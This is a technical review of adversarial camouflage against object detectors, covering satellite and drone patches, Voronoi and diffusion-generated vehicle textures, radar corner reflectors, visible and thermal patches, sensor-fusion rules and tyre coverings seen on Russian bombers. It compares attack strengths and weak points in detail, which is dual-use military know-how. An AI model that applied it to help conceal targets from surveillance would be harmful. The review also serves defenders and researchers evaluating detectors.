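In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) of IQT Labs, an American research group, pasted ten patches from the studies by Thys and by Adhikari onto satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches. On 1,029 test images, the detector had an F1 score of 0.999. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of patches found), and its maximum is 1. The test images contained the same ten patches as the training images,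 so the score doesn't show how well the detector would find new ones.

He then computed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone, a set of drone photographs taken from widely varying heights and angles, where half the labelled objects are under about 34 pixels across. The patches covered 12% to 30% of the vehicle's area, and most were partly see-through, which he hoped would make them harder to spot. They reduced his vehicle detector's mean F1 over the four classes from 0.55 to 0.38. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better.

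He trained the second detector, the patch finder, using 10 of the 24 patches and tested it on all 24. It found them with a mean F1 of 0.68. The table shows six of the patches.

| Patch | Share of vehicle covered | Opacity | In the finder's training set | F1 for vehicles | F1 for patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.55 | |
| Colour | 12% | 0.5 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Colour | 20% | 0.4 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.77 |
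| Colour | 30% | 0.5 | Yes | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Colour | 25% | 1.0 | No | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Black and white | 25% | 1.0 | No | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Black and white | 20% | 0.75 | No | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Mean of all 24 | | | | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Van Etten concluded that the patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide (0.68 versus 0.55). The comparison somewhat favours the patch detector, which apparently only had to find a patch of any kind, while the vehicle detector also had to name the right class, so a van labelled as a car counted as an error. A vehicle detector with a single class would probably have scored higher than 0.55.

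The broader result is better supported. Only four of the 24 patches kept both scores below 0.55, and two of those barely hid the vehicles, with an F1 of 0.49. The finder also did almost as well on the 12 colour patches it hadn't trained on (0.73 on average) as on the 10 it had (0.75). All of these patches came from the same program, run against the same detector on the same photographs, so this shows that the finder can recognise patches similar to those it trained on, but not that it would recognise patches made by someone else.

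The two black-and-white patches suggest that a patch finder might not work on every kind of patch. One of them hid vehicles better than any other patch in the study, and the finder hardly ever found it. Van Etten attributes this to the finder having trained on colour patches. The finder scored 0.80 on a colour patch of the same size and opacity, which fits his explanation. But it also scored 0.82 and 0.87 on two training patches with "gray" in their names, so the lack of colour may not be the whole reason. He did not retrain the finder with black-and-white examples, the obvious next step for a defender who had captured one.

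Van Etten rated each patch by the higher of its two scores. An operator running both detectors could do better, because each would catch some vehicles that the other missed. If one found 40% of the vehicles and the other 70%, with unrelated misses, together they would find 82%. False alarms are the main difficulty, because every vehicle in these tests carried a patch, but almost none would in real footage. If one image in 10,000 shows a patched vehicle, and the patch finder catches 70% of the patches and raises one false alarm per 100 images, only about one alert in 140 would be real. A patch finder is more practical where patterns are common, or where another sensor can check its alerts.

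### Military colours and movable shapes

Designers can avoid garish results by choosing the colours beforehand. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, does this with patterns that resemble the splinter camouflage armies already use. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around seed points, and each spot takes the colour of its nearest seed. The colours come from a fixed palette such as "Forest Spring" or "Sahara", and the search for a pattern that fools detectors can only move the seeds.

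If each spot simply took the nearest seed's colour, a small movement of a seed would change most spots not at all and a few of them abruptly, which gives the search no gradient to follow. The method therefore mixes the colours, giving seed i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ)

where dᵢ is the distance to seed i and τ is 0.001 of the pattern's width. A spot 0.010 from a green seed and 0.012 from a brown one becomes 88% green and 12% brown. Away from the borders, the mixture is practically pure. With 256 seeds, the search adjusts 512 numbers. A free search over the same 256 by 256 grid would adjust 196,608.

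The team tested the patterns on images of people against a control that had the same palette but randomly placed seeds, so the two differed only in where the cells lay. When the program pasted a square of pattern over each person, the computed pattern lowered AP by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than the control did. When it filled in all the clothing of computer-generated people, AP fell from between 0.59 and 0.70 with the control to between 0.26 and 0.29. AP here is the mean over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, so it runs lower than AP50. The team computed the patterns on one version of YOLOv10, and across versions 9 to 12 the average drop was about 0.37.

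A pattern can therefore seriously degrade a detector's performance without unusual colours, at least in digital tests and when it covers most of the target. The paper gives no figure for a pattern with unrestricted colours on the same clothing, so it is unknown how much the limited palette weakens the attack.

The restriction also makes the pattern fragile. When the team repainted a finished pattern in another palette, keeping every cell in place, AP returned to about the level of the control. Changing a single colour weakened the pattern less, and the worst case, lightening the darkest green almost to lime, raised AP by about 0.17. Shrestha and colleagues' decals also depended on the hues available to the search. Dust or fading would shift every colour at once, though by less than a new palette does, and nobody has tested how much of this shift the patterns tolerate.

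The paper concludes that a human observer could not distinguish the patterns from ordinary Voronoi patterns, but it did not test this with observers, and it leaves printing, colour matching and human factors to later studies. The claim is plausible, since both kinds of pattern consist of irregular polygons in the same colours. But it concerns whether the pattern looks suspicious, and a person wearing an unremarkable splinter pattern may still be easy to see.

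### Colours taken from the surroundings

Matching the background goes further, because it aims to make the target itself harder to see. In dual-attribute adversarial camouflage, proposed by another research group in 2021, a program extracts a scene's main colours and their proportions, generates a digital camouflage pattern from them, and uses that pattern to constrain the adversarial search. Hübner and Schwegmann (2024), in *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage patterns for counter-AI reconnaissance*, tried two ways of making such patterns confuse more than one network without losing concealment from people. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, had argued that the features that make an object stand out to a person don't make it stand out to software. If so, a designer has some room to change features that matter to the detector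 without changing what people notice.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing to hide people from drones. Their search minimises

L = L_det + λ (L_colour + L_pattern)

The first term is the largest overlap between the person's true box and any confident "person" box from the detector. L_colour shrinks as the texture's colours get closer to those in a list of military shades, weighted for the place of use. L_pattern keeps local contrast near a chosen level, because real camouflage has moderate contrast at several scales. A separate network estimates the light in the background photograph, and the program renders the clothed figure in that light.

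The texture was computed against Faster R-CNN and made that detector miss 93.0% of people in digital tests. It hid 66.1% of people from YOLOv8 and 40.3% from YOLOv3. Including the two appearance terms raised a colour-similarity score from 64.2% to 75.3%. Yan and colleagues don't report the success rate without those terms, so it is unclear whether the gain in similarity weakened the attack.

The drone setting is also less demanding than it sounds, because the camera looked down at only 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal during the search. A drone at 120 m sees a person at 18 degrees from about 370 m away, and at steeper angles as it approaches. The team printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed a wearer from a drone, and they report that it still worked. But they count every frame in which the detector misses the person as a success, even if it would have missed the same person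 in ordinary clothes.

### Repainting vehicles inside photographs

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* creates vehicle camouflage with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in steps. The team trained an add-on network to steer the model with a mask of the vehicle, the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, and a sample of the style to copy. The sample shows either a ring of ground around the vehicle or something typical of the scene, such as a tree for a car park.

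Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns only to restyle vehicles, without a detector, and is penalised for changing their shading or departing from the sample. The second stage adds a loss that falls as the detector comes to treat the vehicle as background, and another that keeps the colours close to those from the first stage. Without the colour loss, the vehicles drifted away from the intended style. When the team trained everything in one stage instead, the early images often had no recognisable vehicle in them, so the network was rewarded for low detector scores even though there was no vehicle to hide.

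The method's first stage produces something close to ordinary camouflage, which allows a comparison that few other studies offer. The table gives AP50 in per cent, as a range across the two ways of choosing a style.

| Images and detector | Original vehicle | Restyled only | Restyled and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial (LINZ), Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 77.2–92.4 | 18.3–27.5 |
| Aerial (LINZ), ViTDet | 97.8 | 52.9–85.2 | 11.1–13.7 |
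| Everyday (COCO), Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 65.1–67.2 | 15.0–16.6 |
| Everyday (COCO), ViTDet | 91.4 | 72.1–73.6 | 12.5–19.2 |

The last column follows the paper's main results because the appendix appears to have swapped the two datasets in its own comparison. Blending into the surroundings accounts for part of the drop in detection, up to half with ViTDet on aerial images, and the attack on the detector accounts for most of the rest. The abstract's "more than 38%" decrease is the smallest lead over rival methods. Compared with the original images, AP50 fell by 69 to 87 points.

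Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN also transferred to YOLOv8, lowering its score on the aerial images from 95.4% to 19.3%. Two multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, recognised that a vehicle was present in 96.3% of the original aerial images and 10.7% of the edited ones. Because such different types of model failed, the vehicles may have become hard for people to see too. That would make the patterns good camouflage rather than an exploit of a weakness specific to detectors, but nobody tested whether people could still see the vehicles.

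Most of these results come from edited images rather than painted vehicles. Each pattern is made for one picture and one viewpoint, and a vehicle styled after the ground beside it would need repainting whenever it moved. To address the repainting problem, the team cut out vehicles styled after something typical of their scene and placed them on other backgrounds of the same type, including rain, fog and winter. Faster R-CNN's AP50 on those backgrounds was 99.5% for the original vehicles and 38.2% for the camouflaged ones, which is still a large drop, though the test used roughly 50 images. The projector test put the patterns on solid models, but again from a single viewpoint.

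### What the tests of human notice asked

Findings on whether people notice these patterns depend on how the researchers asked. In the main survey for the image-editing method, participants saw an original photograph, a copy with a box around the vehicle, the style sample, and three edited versions, and chose the version that best matched the sample. They chose the team's version 53.1% of the time when the style came from the vehicle's surroundings and 85.3% of the time when it came from something typical of the scene, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On aerial images that used the surroundings as the style, the team's method did no better than a rival called Diff-PGD.

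This measures how well a program copies a style. A box showed participants where the vehicle was, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed it unaided. In another survey, participants chose the team's version as the most natural 71.4% of the time on aerial images and 94.6% on everyday ones. But the other two versions were the team's own method with parts removed, and the most natural of the three may still look odd.

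Similarity scores such as the one in *VFACamou* don't require human volunteers. They compare how much of each colour two images contain and are mostly unaffected by shape, so a flat green rectangle on a lawn can score highly and still be obvious at a glance.

The method closest to real observation is a timed search. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025) used one at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the 2020 aircraft patches. Six people, two of them co-authors of the paper, looked at photographs of dunes and of a city street into which the team had pasted a person in a camouflage suit. They pressed a key when they found the person, then clicked on the spot. They then measured conspicuity by starting with their gaze far from the target and moving it closer until they could recognise a person out of the corner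 of their eye. A well-hidden target is recognised only when it is nearly in the centre of vision.

Suits in the colours of the background took longer to find. In the dunes, people took 883 milliseconds on average to find a matching suit and 671 to find one in city colours. In the city, they took 935 milliseconds to find a matching suit and 860 to find a non-matching one. The observers knew that every picture contained exactly one person, and they failed to locate the person in only 0.3% of trials. Someone monitoring hours of mostly empty footage doesn't know whether anyone is there, so the experiment can rank the suits but gives little indication of how often a real observer would miss one. A better test would include empty scenes and show each picture once, so that misses and false alarms could both occur. None of the vehicle studies here ran even the simpler search test.

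### Detectors as stand-ins for observers

TNO ran the search experiment to find out whether software could replace the volunteers. Van der Burg and colleagues compared people's results with the confidence scores of a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, on the same 64 pictures. The detector was usually more confident about targets that people found quickly. Its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.76 with conspicuity and −0.65 with search time, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and −1 means the order is reversed.

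The agreement was weaker on 14 frames from a film of a man in Dutch army camouflage walking through a wood. Conspicuity still correlated with confidence at 0.58, but with so few frames the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.85. The correlation with search time was −0.30, which could easily be due to chance. The conference paper that preceded the study, *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet, 2022), had described the agreement as close for a soldier walking through a rural scene.

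One exception was a suit with a blotchy fractal pattern in dune colours, which had enough contrast to break up the outline of the body. The detector often missed the wearer at close range, both in the dunes and in the city. In the city, its confidence rose as the figure became smaller and the blotches blurred together. People, however, found suits in dune colours more easily in the city than suits in city colours.

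This exception matters most for adversarial camouflage. Nobody had designed the blotches to fool a detector, yet the detector and people judged them differently. An adversarial search looks for such cases, so a low detector score is not evidence that a person would miss the same vehicle. TNO's stand-in may be useful for comparing ordinary suits, but using it to show that an adversarial pattern is inconspicuous would be circular.

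Duijnhouwer (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, a Delft thesis supervised partly at TNO, similarly objects that automated evaluation of camouflage may not reflect what people perceive. He generated synthetic scenes with many variations of a pattern, had people search them, and trained a model on the results to predict camouflage performance. The thesis record, *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics*, reports evidence that this can work and recommends ways to make the model more accurate. Such a model could in principle give the adversarial searches a penalty based on what people found, which they lack, instead of one based on colour statistics.

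### A cost, and how large it is

Requiring a pattern to be inconspicuous can't improve the best possible attack, because a search over all patterns already includes the inconspicuous ones. But this doesn't establish how much the requirement weakens the attack, and no real search finds the best pattern, so a restricted search can sometimes do better. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted their decal to printable colours, the attack became stronger on three of six segmentation models.

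Fooling detectors and escaping human notice can be compatible aims. A vehicle that resembles its background is harder for people to see and usually harder for a detector too, as both the TNO correlations and the restyled vehicles show. The aims conflict when the pattern covers only a small area. A patch on a fifth of a car has to be strong to outweigh the rest of the car, and Van Etten's colour patches became easier to find as they became more effective. A pattern over the whole surface can spread its effect, which is probably why the Voronoi patterns had little effect as pasted squares but a large one as clothing.

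In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), Wang et al. tried to draw both the detector's attention and people's away from a car with a natural-looking texture. Even when it covered a whole simulated car, their texture hid the car from YOLOv5 much less well than *FCA*'s unrestrained one, though the *FCA* team ran that comparison itself. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a natural-looking texture with a conspicuous one.

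Efforts to deceive both detectors and people continue, several of them at military institutions. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022), from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, has this aim, as does *HE-DMDeception* (2025), whose team includes the Chinese army's engineering university. In digital tests from 2026, patterns in plain military colours cut a detector's AP by more than half, which suggests that inconspicuous patterns now lose less attack strength. But these patterns depend on exact colours, a particular background or a single viewpoint, which are not guaranteed for a vehicle outdoors. None of these studies has yet shown an inconspicuous pattern that works on a real vehicle from several directions and that people searching for the vehicle also miss.

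## Whether radar, thermal and multispectral sensors expose the camouflage

A pattern computed for a colour camera changes a vehicle's colours and little else. Radar waves about 3 cm long pass through a printed film a tenth of a millimetre thick and bounce off the steel beneath it. A thermal camera records a warm engine and a sun-heated roof much as it would under ordinary paint. Near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible range, passes through most coloured inks, so a near-infrared camera may record little of the pattern. By this argument, adding a second kind of sensor exposes the camouflage.

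Zhang and colleagues at RAND state without qualification that a printed patch over a valuable target would not fool a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). They inferred this from how the sensors work and did not test a printed patch with radar. The closest measurement is TNO's test of faint patterns added to video, in which a pattern computed for a visible-light detector hardly affected the infrared detectors.

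A radar, thermal or multispectral image can still show a vehicle that is camouflaged against ordinary cameras. But the image helps only if software finds the vehicle in it and the system that combines the sensors gives that detection enough weight. An attacker can also add something to counter the second sensor, such as a radar reflector or a film that emits little heat.

### How radar images a vehicle

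Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses sideways from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. A longer antenna resolves finer detail, but one that fits on a satellite is far too short to pick out a car. SAR therefore combines the echoes from many points along the flight path, as though one very long antenna had recorded them. A more distant target stays in the beam longer, which lengthens the combined antenna, so resolution need not get worse with distance as a camera's does.

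A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image is a grey picture in which brightness shows how much of the radar pulse came back. A smooth road reflects the pulse away from the radar and looks dark, while metal surfaces that meet at right angles send it straight back and look bright, so vehicles tend to stand out. SAR works at night and through cloud. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can also penetrate vegetation, though short wavelengths do not get far through leaves.

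Radar images are hard for people to read, so software does much of the interpretation. Networks name the vehicle correctly more than 99% of the time on MSTAR, a set of radar pictures of ten types of vehicle that US military researchers made in the 1990s. But each picture is cropped around a single vehicle, so the network never has to find one. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector RetinaNet to find and name the vehicles in pictures stitched into larger radar scenes, and its mean AP over the ten types was 57%. Some of the errors were probably wrong names rather than missed vehicles. Still, if a radar records a patterned truck clearly, the software may not report it.

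### Reflectors that confuse radar software

To change a radar image, an attacker has to change the echoes. The simplest tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. It reflects pulses from a wide range of directions back toward their source. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector a foot (30 cm) wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, meaning its echo is as strong as that of a metal sphere with that cross-sectional area.

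They simulated the echo of such a reflector and added it to the centre of each vehicle in their test scenes, which cut mean AP from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene left it at 57%. After they retrained the detector on images with a reflector at the centre of the vehicle, mean AP recovered to 56%. They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide something, because the defender can train the detector to find vehicles despite them.

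The retraining result is weaker than it looks because the defender knew where the reflector would be. A detector that has learned to ignore a bright spot in the middle of a vehicle may still fail when the spot is at one end. The simulated brightness is also doubtful, because the reflector's echo was calculated for a Ku-band radar, while MSTAR's images come from an X-band radar. The same reflector would look dimmer at X-band's longer wavelength.

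*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) treats the placement of reflectors as an optimisation problem. Earlier simulated attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. *SAIPAS* instead computes one layout for all directions, much as a whole-car texture has to work from every viewpoint. Each reflector gives a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four facing evenly spaced directions cover the full circle. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best layouts found so far, chooses where on or near the vehicle each reflector stands and how it tilts.

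The target was AConvNet, a network designed to identify vehicles in radar images. Without reflectors, it classified 99.6% of images correctly. The fooling rate is the share of those correctly classified images that the network gets wrong once the reflectors are added.

| Simulated reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Three, computed layout | 40.7% |
| Four, computed layout | 69.1% |
| Eight, computed layout | 82.2% |
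| Four, each free to face any direction | 47.3% |
| Four, random positions and tilts | 7.4% |

The random layout is a size-matched control, and it shows that the computed placement matters far more than having four bright objects in the scene. RAND's single reflector was very effective without any search beyond putting it on the vehicle. The two results may differ because of brightness. Lemeire and colleagues set each reflector's peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels so that it could not dominate the image. Their radar data have no absolute scale, so this level was an assumption, and changing it would change the fooling rate.

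The layout computed on AConvNet also worked against other networks. It fooled AlexNet, an older general-purpose network, in 76.9% of pictures. MobileNetV2 was fooled least often.

*SAIPAS* uses only simulation, and its attacker knows the radar's technical specifications and, in the main test, the network itself. The program adds the reflectors' echoes to the picture of the vehicle but leaves out pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. All the pictures of one type of vehicle show the same scene, so a reflector layout may not work for another vehicle of that type on different ground.

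In this test, fooling the network means making it misclassify a vehicle, such as by labelling a tank as a truck. That matters to an army counting tanks, but it doesn't conceal that something is there. Reflectors add radar echoes to the scene, and a vehicle covered in printed film still returns all of its own echoes.

Lemeire and colleagues argue that visual subtlety matters less for radar reflectors because people find radar images so hard to read. Zhang and colleagues expect the reflectors' bright spots to draw attention, since simple image processing can find them without a neural network, and an operator may then send a camera to look. Each view is plausible in some places, because four more bright points would hardly matter in a town full of metal corners but would stand out in an empty field.

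Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recogniser and that every evaluation had been a simulation. Their statement covers published research up to 2025. A later flight test may have made it out of date, and armies would probably keep their trials secret. Zhang and colleagues mention transmitters that send false echoes to the radar, but these can deceive human analysts as well as software, so they don't depend on a weakness in a neural network.

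### What near-infrared bands add

Near-infrared cameras record reflected sunlight, while thermal cameras record heat. Green leaves reflect roughly half of the near-infrared light that reaches them but only about a tenth of the green light. A paint that matches the leaves to the eye can therefore look much darker than the leaves in a near-infrared image.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, found that the median contrast between camouflaged objects and their backgrounds was about twice as high in near-infrared bands as in visible bands. They used MCOD, a set of 1,527 images with eight wavelength bands each, two of them in the near infrared. For each band they calculated the Michelson contrast, which is the difference in brightness between object and background divided by the sum of the two brightnesses. For example, if leaves reflect 10% of green light and a painted panel reflects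 11%, the contrast is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. If the leaves reflect 50% of near-infrared light and the panel 30%, it is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

The extra bands also helped software find the objects. Gupta and Gupta trained their own network to outline camouflaged objects, once on ordinary colour images and once on all eight bands. Its F-measure, a score similar to F1, was 0.707 with colour images and 0.805 with all eight bands. The four older networks they tested also scored higher with all eight bands, by 0.03 to 0.24.

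These figures concern ordinary camouflage, and the paper's main example is an insect. A vehicle in an adversarial pattern is a different problem, because it is often easy to see in a colour photograph and only the detector misses it. Near-infrared bands would help if the pattern faded in them. A pattern printed in cyan, magenta and yellow inks probably would fade, leaving the film underneath and any black ink visible. Whether a painted pattern fades depends on the pigment, and armies have long used green paints that reflect near-infrared light much as leaves do.

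How well the extra bands expose camouflage also depends on how the detector uses them. A separate near-infrared detector never receives the misleading colours, but a network that takes all eight bands as one input does, and the pattern can distort the features it computes from the bands together. Gupta and Gupta's network starts from weights learned on colour photographs and gives every additional band the average of the red, green and blue weights. This reduces the training data needed but may also carry over some weaknesses of colour detectors. The doubled contrast on an insect doesn't show whether it does.

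### Patches for visible and thermal cameras together

Several designs use the same patch against both colour and thermal cameras. UNIAP, the successor to the aerogel patch of Wei, Yu and Huang described earlier, fits one shape to both kinds of image. TOUAP, from 2023, is a two-stage patch design. CDUPatch uses colour alone to affect both cameras, since dark surfaces get hotter in the sun.

*MEC-Patch* uses a patch divided into rings and sectors like a dartboard. A search assigns each cell one of 26 industrial materials with known colour and emissivity. Dark-coated aluminium and dark ceramic look alike to a colour camera, but the ceramic looks much hotter to a thermal camera. The goal is a low detector score in both colour and thermal images, with a patch that is small and close in colour to its background. The patch may cover up to 30% of the box around the vehicle.

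On three public sets of paired images, the patch made five detectors miss or mislabel 64% to 86% of targets. In simulated scenes such as snow, desert and a city at night, the rate was 53.5% to 59.0%, compared with 15.2% to 21.4% for UNIAP and at most 1.4% for a random patch. When the search fitted infrared brightness directly instead of choosing materials, the infrared success rate on YOLOv5 fell from 76.8% to 17.4%.

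*MEC-Patch* reports no physical test, and its heat calculation makes the patch seem more effective than it would be on a vehicle. The formula leaves out reflected heat, so the calculated contrast between two materials remains at any temperature. On a real vehicle, the contrast disappears when the patch is as warm as its surroundings, as it does for aluminium film on a car bonnet.

For two cells with emissivities of 0.15 and 0.90, both at 40 °C in surroundings at 25 °C, the formula gives a contrast of 0.75 × 545 = 409 W/m², where 545 W/m² is the emission of a perfect radiator at 40 °C. A perfect radiator at 25 °C emits 448 W/m², so including heat reflected from the surroundings reduces the contrast to 0.75 × (545 − 448) = 73 W/m². The paper argues that emission dominates when the object is warmer than its environment, but the low-emissivity cell here reflects more than four times as much heat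 as it emits. The error is smaller on a roof that reflects a cold, clear sky. The claim that the pattern stays stable from day to night is therefore doubtful, and the claim about a stationary car at dawn is probably wrong.

Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked the step at which a network combines a visible and an infrared image. They tested their method, CamoShift, on three detectors, including COMO and C2Former, which mix features from the two images before deciding where the objects are. One part of CamoShift computes a patch that looks like rust, dried mud or similar, and a second network predicts how that patch would appear in infrared. The other part erases the vehicle from the infrared image, fills in the gap, and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away, so its position differs between the two images.

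An attack counted as successful only if the detector found nothing at either position. On COMO, the success rate was 57–66% across four datasets, and average precision fell from 86–93% to 22–33%. On YOLOv8, the success rate was 78.4%, but it rose to 93.7% under a looser rule that checks only the original position, because that rule counts detections in the wrong place as successes.

Paint cannot move a vehicle's heat sideways, so the success rate without the shift matters most for camouflage. The reported rate for COMO on one drone dataset was 53.1% with just the patch and its predicted infrared appearance, and 44.2% once the patch also had to look natural. Adding the shift raised this to 60.2%, and balancing the aims of the search better raised it to 64.2%. The predicted infrared appearance is also a weak point, because the second network learned it from paired photographs without modelling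 heat. Rust-coloured paint need not be as warm as it appears in the pictures.

The two papers tested the same older patches against the same detector, YOLOv8, on two of the same datasets. DroneVehicle contains vehicles seen from drones, and LLVIP contains pedestrians in poor light. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Patch | DroneVehicle, *MEC-Patch* | DroneVehicle, Zhu and colleagues | LLVIP, *MEC-Patch* | LLVIP, Zhu and colleagues |
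|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| TOUAP | 21.0 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 20.4 |
| UNIAP | 33.7 | 51.2 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| CDUPatch | 57.5 | 51.6 | 63.0 | 18.1 |
| The paper's own | 81.7 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 64.3 |

CDUPatch succeeds 63% of the time in one paper and 18% in the other on the same pictures of pedestrians. Part of the gap arises because Zhu and colleagues computed every patch against COMO and then transferred it to YOLOv8. As with the whole-car textures, each team's own method performed best in its own test. The older patches beat random ones by a wide margin in nearly every case, so patches that affect both bands seem possible, at least when pasted digitally into pictures. Although TOUAP's full title refers to attacks "in the physical world", both comparisons are digital.

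Training YOLOv8 on attacked images lowered CamoShift's success rate from 78.4% to 52.1%, and two other defences, which clean up the image or the network's features, lowered it by about 4 to 5 percentage points. These tests included the shift, so they don't show how well the defences work against a patch alone.

### Several sensors and one decision

A drone with colour and thermal cameras could detect a patterned vehicle with either one, but its software may use only one of them. Radar may not be available at all. ICEYE and Capella Space operated 48 and 7 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites respectively in June 2025, according to Lemeire and colleagues, but a satellite that passes in the afternoon can't help an operator who needs to locate a truck that morning.

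In an invented example, all three sensors look at the same place at the same time. The colour camera's detector finds an unpatterned vehicle 90% of the time, the thermal detector 80% and the radar detector 70%. Each raises a false alarm at 1% of empty places, and their errors are independent. A pattern that works against a detector cuts that detector's rate to 10%. The table shows how often the combined system reports the vehicle under four rules for combining the three results.

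| Rule for raising an alert | No pattern | Colour camera fooled | Colour and thermal cameras fooled | False alerts per 10,000 empty places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99% | 95% | 76% | 297 |
| At least two of three | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3 |
| All three | 50% | 6% | 1% | Fewer than 1 |
| Colour camera, then either of the others to confirm | 85% | 9% | 7% | 2 |

If a detection by any one of the three sensors raises an alert, a pattern that fools only the colour camera hardly matters, but the operator has to check about 300 false alerts for every 10,000 empty places. Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates the false alerts, but when the pattern fools the colour camera, the thermal camera and the radar must both detect the vehicle. If the pattern also fools the thermal camera, the system misses the vehicle even when the radar detects it.

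Under the last rule, the camera searches a wide area and the other sensors check only what it finds. This saves effort, but if a painted pattern fools the camera, the two other sensors overhead add very little. Against such patterns, it would be better to let any sensor start a check and have the operator focus on cases where the sensors disagree.

*MEC-Patch* reports success against YOLOv5 in 64.2% of visible images and 76.8% of infrared ones. If these rates belong to separate detectors looking at the same targets, a system using the any-one rule, which accepts a detection from either, would miss a target only when both failed, in 41% to 64% of cases. So even a patch designed for both cameras would lose some of its effect under this rule.

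Networks that mix the images earlier give no separate result for each sensor to inspect. They can find a vehicle that is too faint in each image alone, but a misleading input can also weaken the evidence from a sound one. Zhu and colleagues found large differences between such networks. A patch and shift computed on COMO succeeded in 64% of cases against COMO itself, 78% against YOLOv8, which they treat as the plain baseline, and 87% against C2Former. A network designed to combine sensors is therefore not automatically harder to fool than a plainer one.

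Paint can't produce this shift, but real cameras misalign on their own. Zhu and colleagues describe the shift as the mismatch that arises when two cameras expose at different moments, and they limit it to 12 pixels in each direction for the smallest objects. At 10 cm per pixel, that is 1.2 m, which a car moving at 50 km/h covers in about 0.09 seconds. Natural errors would rarely be as harmful as computed ones, since the search picks the worst direction, but an operator whose two cameras expose a tenth of a second apart may lose some of the benefit of having both.

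Sensors can also fail together without an attack. A tree hides a truck from the colour camera and the thermal camera at once, so the table's assumption that sensors fail independently is optimistic. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. By RAND's account, two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed.

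The car's software also seems to have relied on whichever sensor was detecting something at the time, and it discarded an object's history whenever the object's class changed. The class it assigned to the woman changed at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so it never had a long enough track to predict that she would cross the car's path, although it detected something there throughout.

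Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a running list of objects and match each new detection to it by position, whatever class the detector assigns. Detections of a patterned vehicle would then add up over time as well as across sensors. If a radar pass finds a truck at the edge of a wood and the detector then finds nothing there in a drone's image, the entry stays on the list, and the contradiction gives someone a reason to look at the image.

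## What has been seen on the battlefield since 2023

In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have laid car tyres on bombers and painted army trucks in bold stripes, and many commentators see both as attempts to confuse target-recognition software. Photographs confirm the tyres and stripes, but commentators infer their purpose from timing, bloggers' captions and general knowledge of how detectors work.

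### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images began to show dark coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 km from the Ukrainian border, and sharper images showed that these were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on the upper fuselage. Some of the Tu-95s also had tyres along the wings. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* described what appeared to be the same covering on a smaller strike aircraft at Voronezh in a satellite image from 6 September.

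Some observers thought the tyres were armour. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces are using car tires to try and protect Tu-95 bombers* (2023) reported the view that they were probably meant to stop kamikaze drones. In CNN's *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, Cotovio and Mezzofiore quoted a researcher who thought tyres could catch fragments from an explosion above the plane. A drone manufacturer told them that the tyres might reduce a bomber's heat signature but would not hide it from infrared cameras. A NATO official said the alliance did not know whether the tyres would have any effect.

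The War Zone, a defence news site, argued that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. According to a Ukrainian official, GPS guides the missile to a set location, where it compares the view from an infrared camera with a stored picture of the target. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match. Rubber heats and cools at a different rate from an aircraft's skin, so a layer of tyres could change the aircraft's infrared image enough to prevent a match.

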